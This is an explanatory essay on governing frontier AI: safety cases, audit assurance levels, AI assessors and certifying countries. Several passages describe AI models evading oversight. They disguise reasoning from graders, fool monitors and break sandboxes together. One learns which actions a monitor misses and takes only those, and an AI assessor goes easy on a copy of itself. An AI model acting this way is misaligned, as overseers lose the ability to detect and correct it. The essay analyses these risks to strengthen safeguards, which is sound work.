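A developer that stops on its own may fall behind its rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI now wants all frontier developers to accept common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers could exceed each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't proposed an exact limit or said how a developer would pass a check. It suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to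 tell when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity is easy to measure but, like the computing power used in training, it is only a rough guide to danger.

Someone has to enforce common limits. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. If no outsiders help write the criteria, the three companies will decide what standards their own models must meet.

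### Safety cases

Someone who approves a training run needs a reason to believe it is safe. In nuclear power and some other industries, the operator must provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

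*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) groups the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

As AI improves, the easier arguments for its safety stop working. A developer can't claim that a model is harmless once it can break into other companies' systems. Controls may still contain a human-level system if people maintain them. Far superhuman AI might defeat any control, so developers would have to show that the AI itself is trustworthy, and there is no settled way to measure that.

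OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, is the most concrete proposal from a developer so far. It argues that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures:

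- **During training,** developers should check the data, penalise models that exploit flaws in a task, and stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it.
- **To contain a model,** they should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with versions from the current training run.
- **To monitor it,** they should store records that nobody can alter, and use a live alarm that alerts a person and pauses the run automatically.

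According to thezvi, the guidelines also ask for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Recorded dissents might have helped at Boeing. But all three approvers work inside the company, and the guidelines cover only training, so they don't apply when employees or customers start using the model.

Such a case relies on several layers of protection, and the combined risk depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 runs, the monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, and the sandbox fails to contain 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous attempt gets through once in 10 million runs. But a model clever enough to fool the monitor may also be clever enough to break the sandbox. If the two always fail together, an attempt gets through once in 100,000 runs, which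 is 100 times as often. An assessor should therefore spend more time checking whether the layers fail independently than measuring how strong each one is.

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows how an outsider might check such an argument. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the others, because if a model can plan without leaving a trace in its written reasoning, a lack of observed attempts is only weak evidence that there were none.

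*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) argues that AI alignment researchers' approach to safety cases has limitations, and draws on methods from older industries to improve it. Those industries have also had failures. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers had recently completed a long safety case. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The people who wrote it had set out to document the aircraft's safety instead of looking for dangers.

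An AI developer under pressure to start its next training run could easily do the same. A safety case should therefore go to someone whose job is to find flaws in it and who can stop the run.

### What each level of audit can miss

An assessor also has to know whether the evidence in a safety case is genuine. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor takes on trust. They estimated the dates in the table in January 2026, and their dates for the two highest levels assume large investments. They call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

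| Level | Length | What auditors could still miss | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
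| 4 | Continuous | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure.

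The third level would let auditors examine any system or decision and track the company's computing power, so that they would detect a large secret training run. Someone other than the company would have to pay them. At the fourth level, several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, check the hardware itself and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

The main obstacle is technical, because tracking computing power is difficult and the tools for it are immature. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Even at $5 million a year each, top-level audits of six developers would cost $30 million a year, which is very little by the industry's standards.

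The levels were also designed to guard against dishonest companies more than dishonest models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor at the third level could still miss unknown weaknesses in the best methods of aligning AI. Suppose a developer hides nothing and follows every procedure, but its training method has produced a model that deceives it. The auditors could truthfully confirm everything the company told them, and the model would still be dangerous. A high assurance level is necessary for human-level AI, but it can't make up for the gaps in alignment science.

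### AI systems as assessors

AI assessors could read everything that thousands of AI agents do, which is more than people can read, and developers have already started to use them. OpenAI's guidelines recommend using AI agents to clean up training data, and OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having its own models attack them.

AI assessors might also help when the evidence is confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for a company to share directly. In principle, two rivals could agree on an assessor, let it read one company's confidential records, and receive only its answer to an agreed question. They could then delete the assessor, whereas a human auditor would remember what she had read.

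An AI assessor would itself have to be assessed. It might share the blind spots of the model it assesses, or go easy on a copy of itself. A high average detection rate can also mislead. Suppose an AI monitor catches 98% of dangerous actions. If a model takes 1,000 such actions at random, the monitor misses about 20 but raises about 980 alarms, which make it clear that something is wrong. If the model has learned which actions the monitor misses and takes only those, the monitor raises no alarms.

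People can check an AI assessor by planting known faults to see whether it finds them, and by re-checking a random sample of its work. They can also use an assessor from a different developer, or an older and weaker model that they have more reason to trust.

These precautions get weaker as the gap in ability grows. One idea for far superhuman AI is a chain in which people check a slightly smarter system, which checks a smarter one, and so on. If each link had a 95% chance of being sound, there would be only about a 60% chance that all the links in a chain of ten were sound. For human-level AI, people can still check the assessor's reasoning, so it makes sense to let AI do most of the reading while people decide whether to issue the certificate.

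### Certifying countries

Cihon and colleagues suggested that certification could also build trust between rivals. If each developer knew that the others were being careful, it would have less reason to rush. OpenAI and Anthropic set a small precedent in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. But those models were already public, so neither company had to reveal its next one. Governments racing to build human-level AI would have much more to hide.

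*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's regulators enforce agreed minimum standards. Other countries would ban imports of goods made with AI that comes from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips.

A country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. Sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost, but under this plan a country that kept trading with an outsider would risk its own access to the market. Each country would regulate its own companies, so it wouldn't have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

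The proposal needs agreement on minimum standards, which doesn't exist yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty jurisdictions cover the same subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define the general-purpose AI they regulate, but only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The same model might need an assessment in one country and fall outside the rules in another.

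Aviation is one of the models for the plan. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has audited countries' safety oversight since 1999. It can't ground aircraft, so the pressure to comply comes from other countries, which control access to their own airports. In 2021 the FAA decided that Mexico's oversight fell below international standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its top rating in 2023.

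Restricting market access worked as a penalty in that case. But the US regulator that made that judgement had also approved the 737 MAX. A regulator with good oversight in general may still not understand a particular dangerous product. Restricting Mexico's airlines is also much easier than cutting off the United States or China, whose AI other countries may depend on.

Nuclear safeguards have a more troubling record. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it. North Korea showed that detecting a violation doesn't stop a country that is willing to accept the consequences. In 1992, inspectors found that the country's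 account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea refused further access, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material in one important way. Stealing plutonium leaves a store short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors would have to track the chips instead, and Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of specialised hardware with a unique number for each device. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might need audits at their fourth level, which nobody can yet carry out.

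Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence agencies, because they expect agreement on it to take longer. Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap, since the five recognised nuclear powers don't have to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. If a government built the first human-level system in a military laboratory, its country could hold a valid certificate even though the assessment never covered that system.
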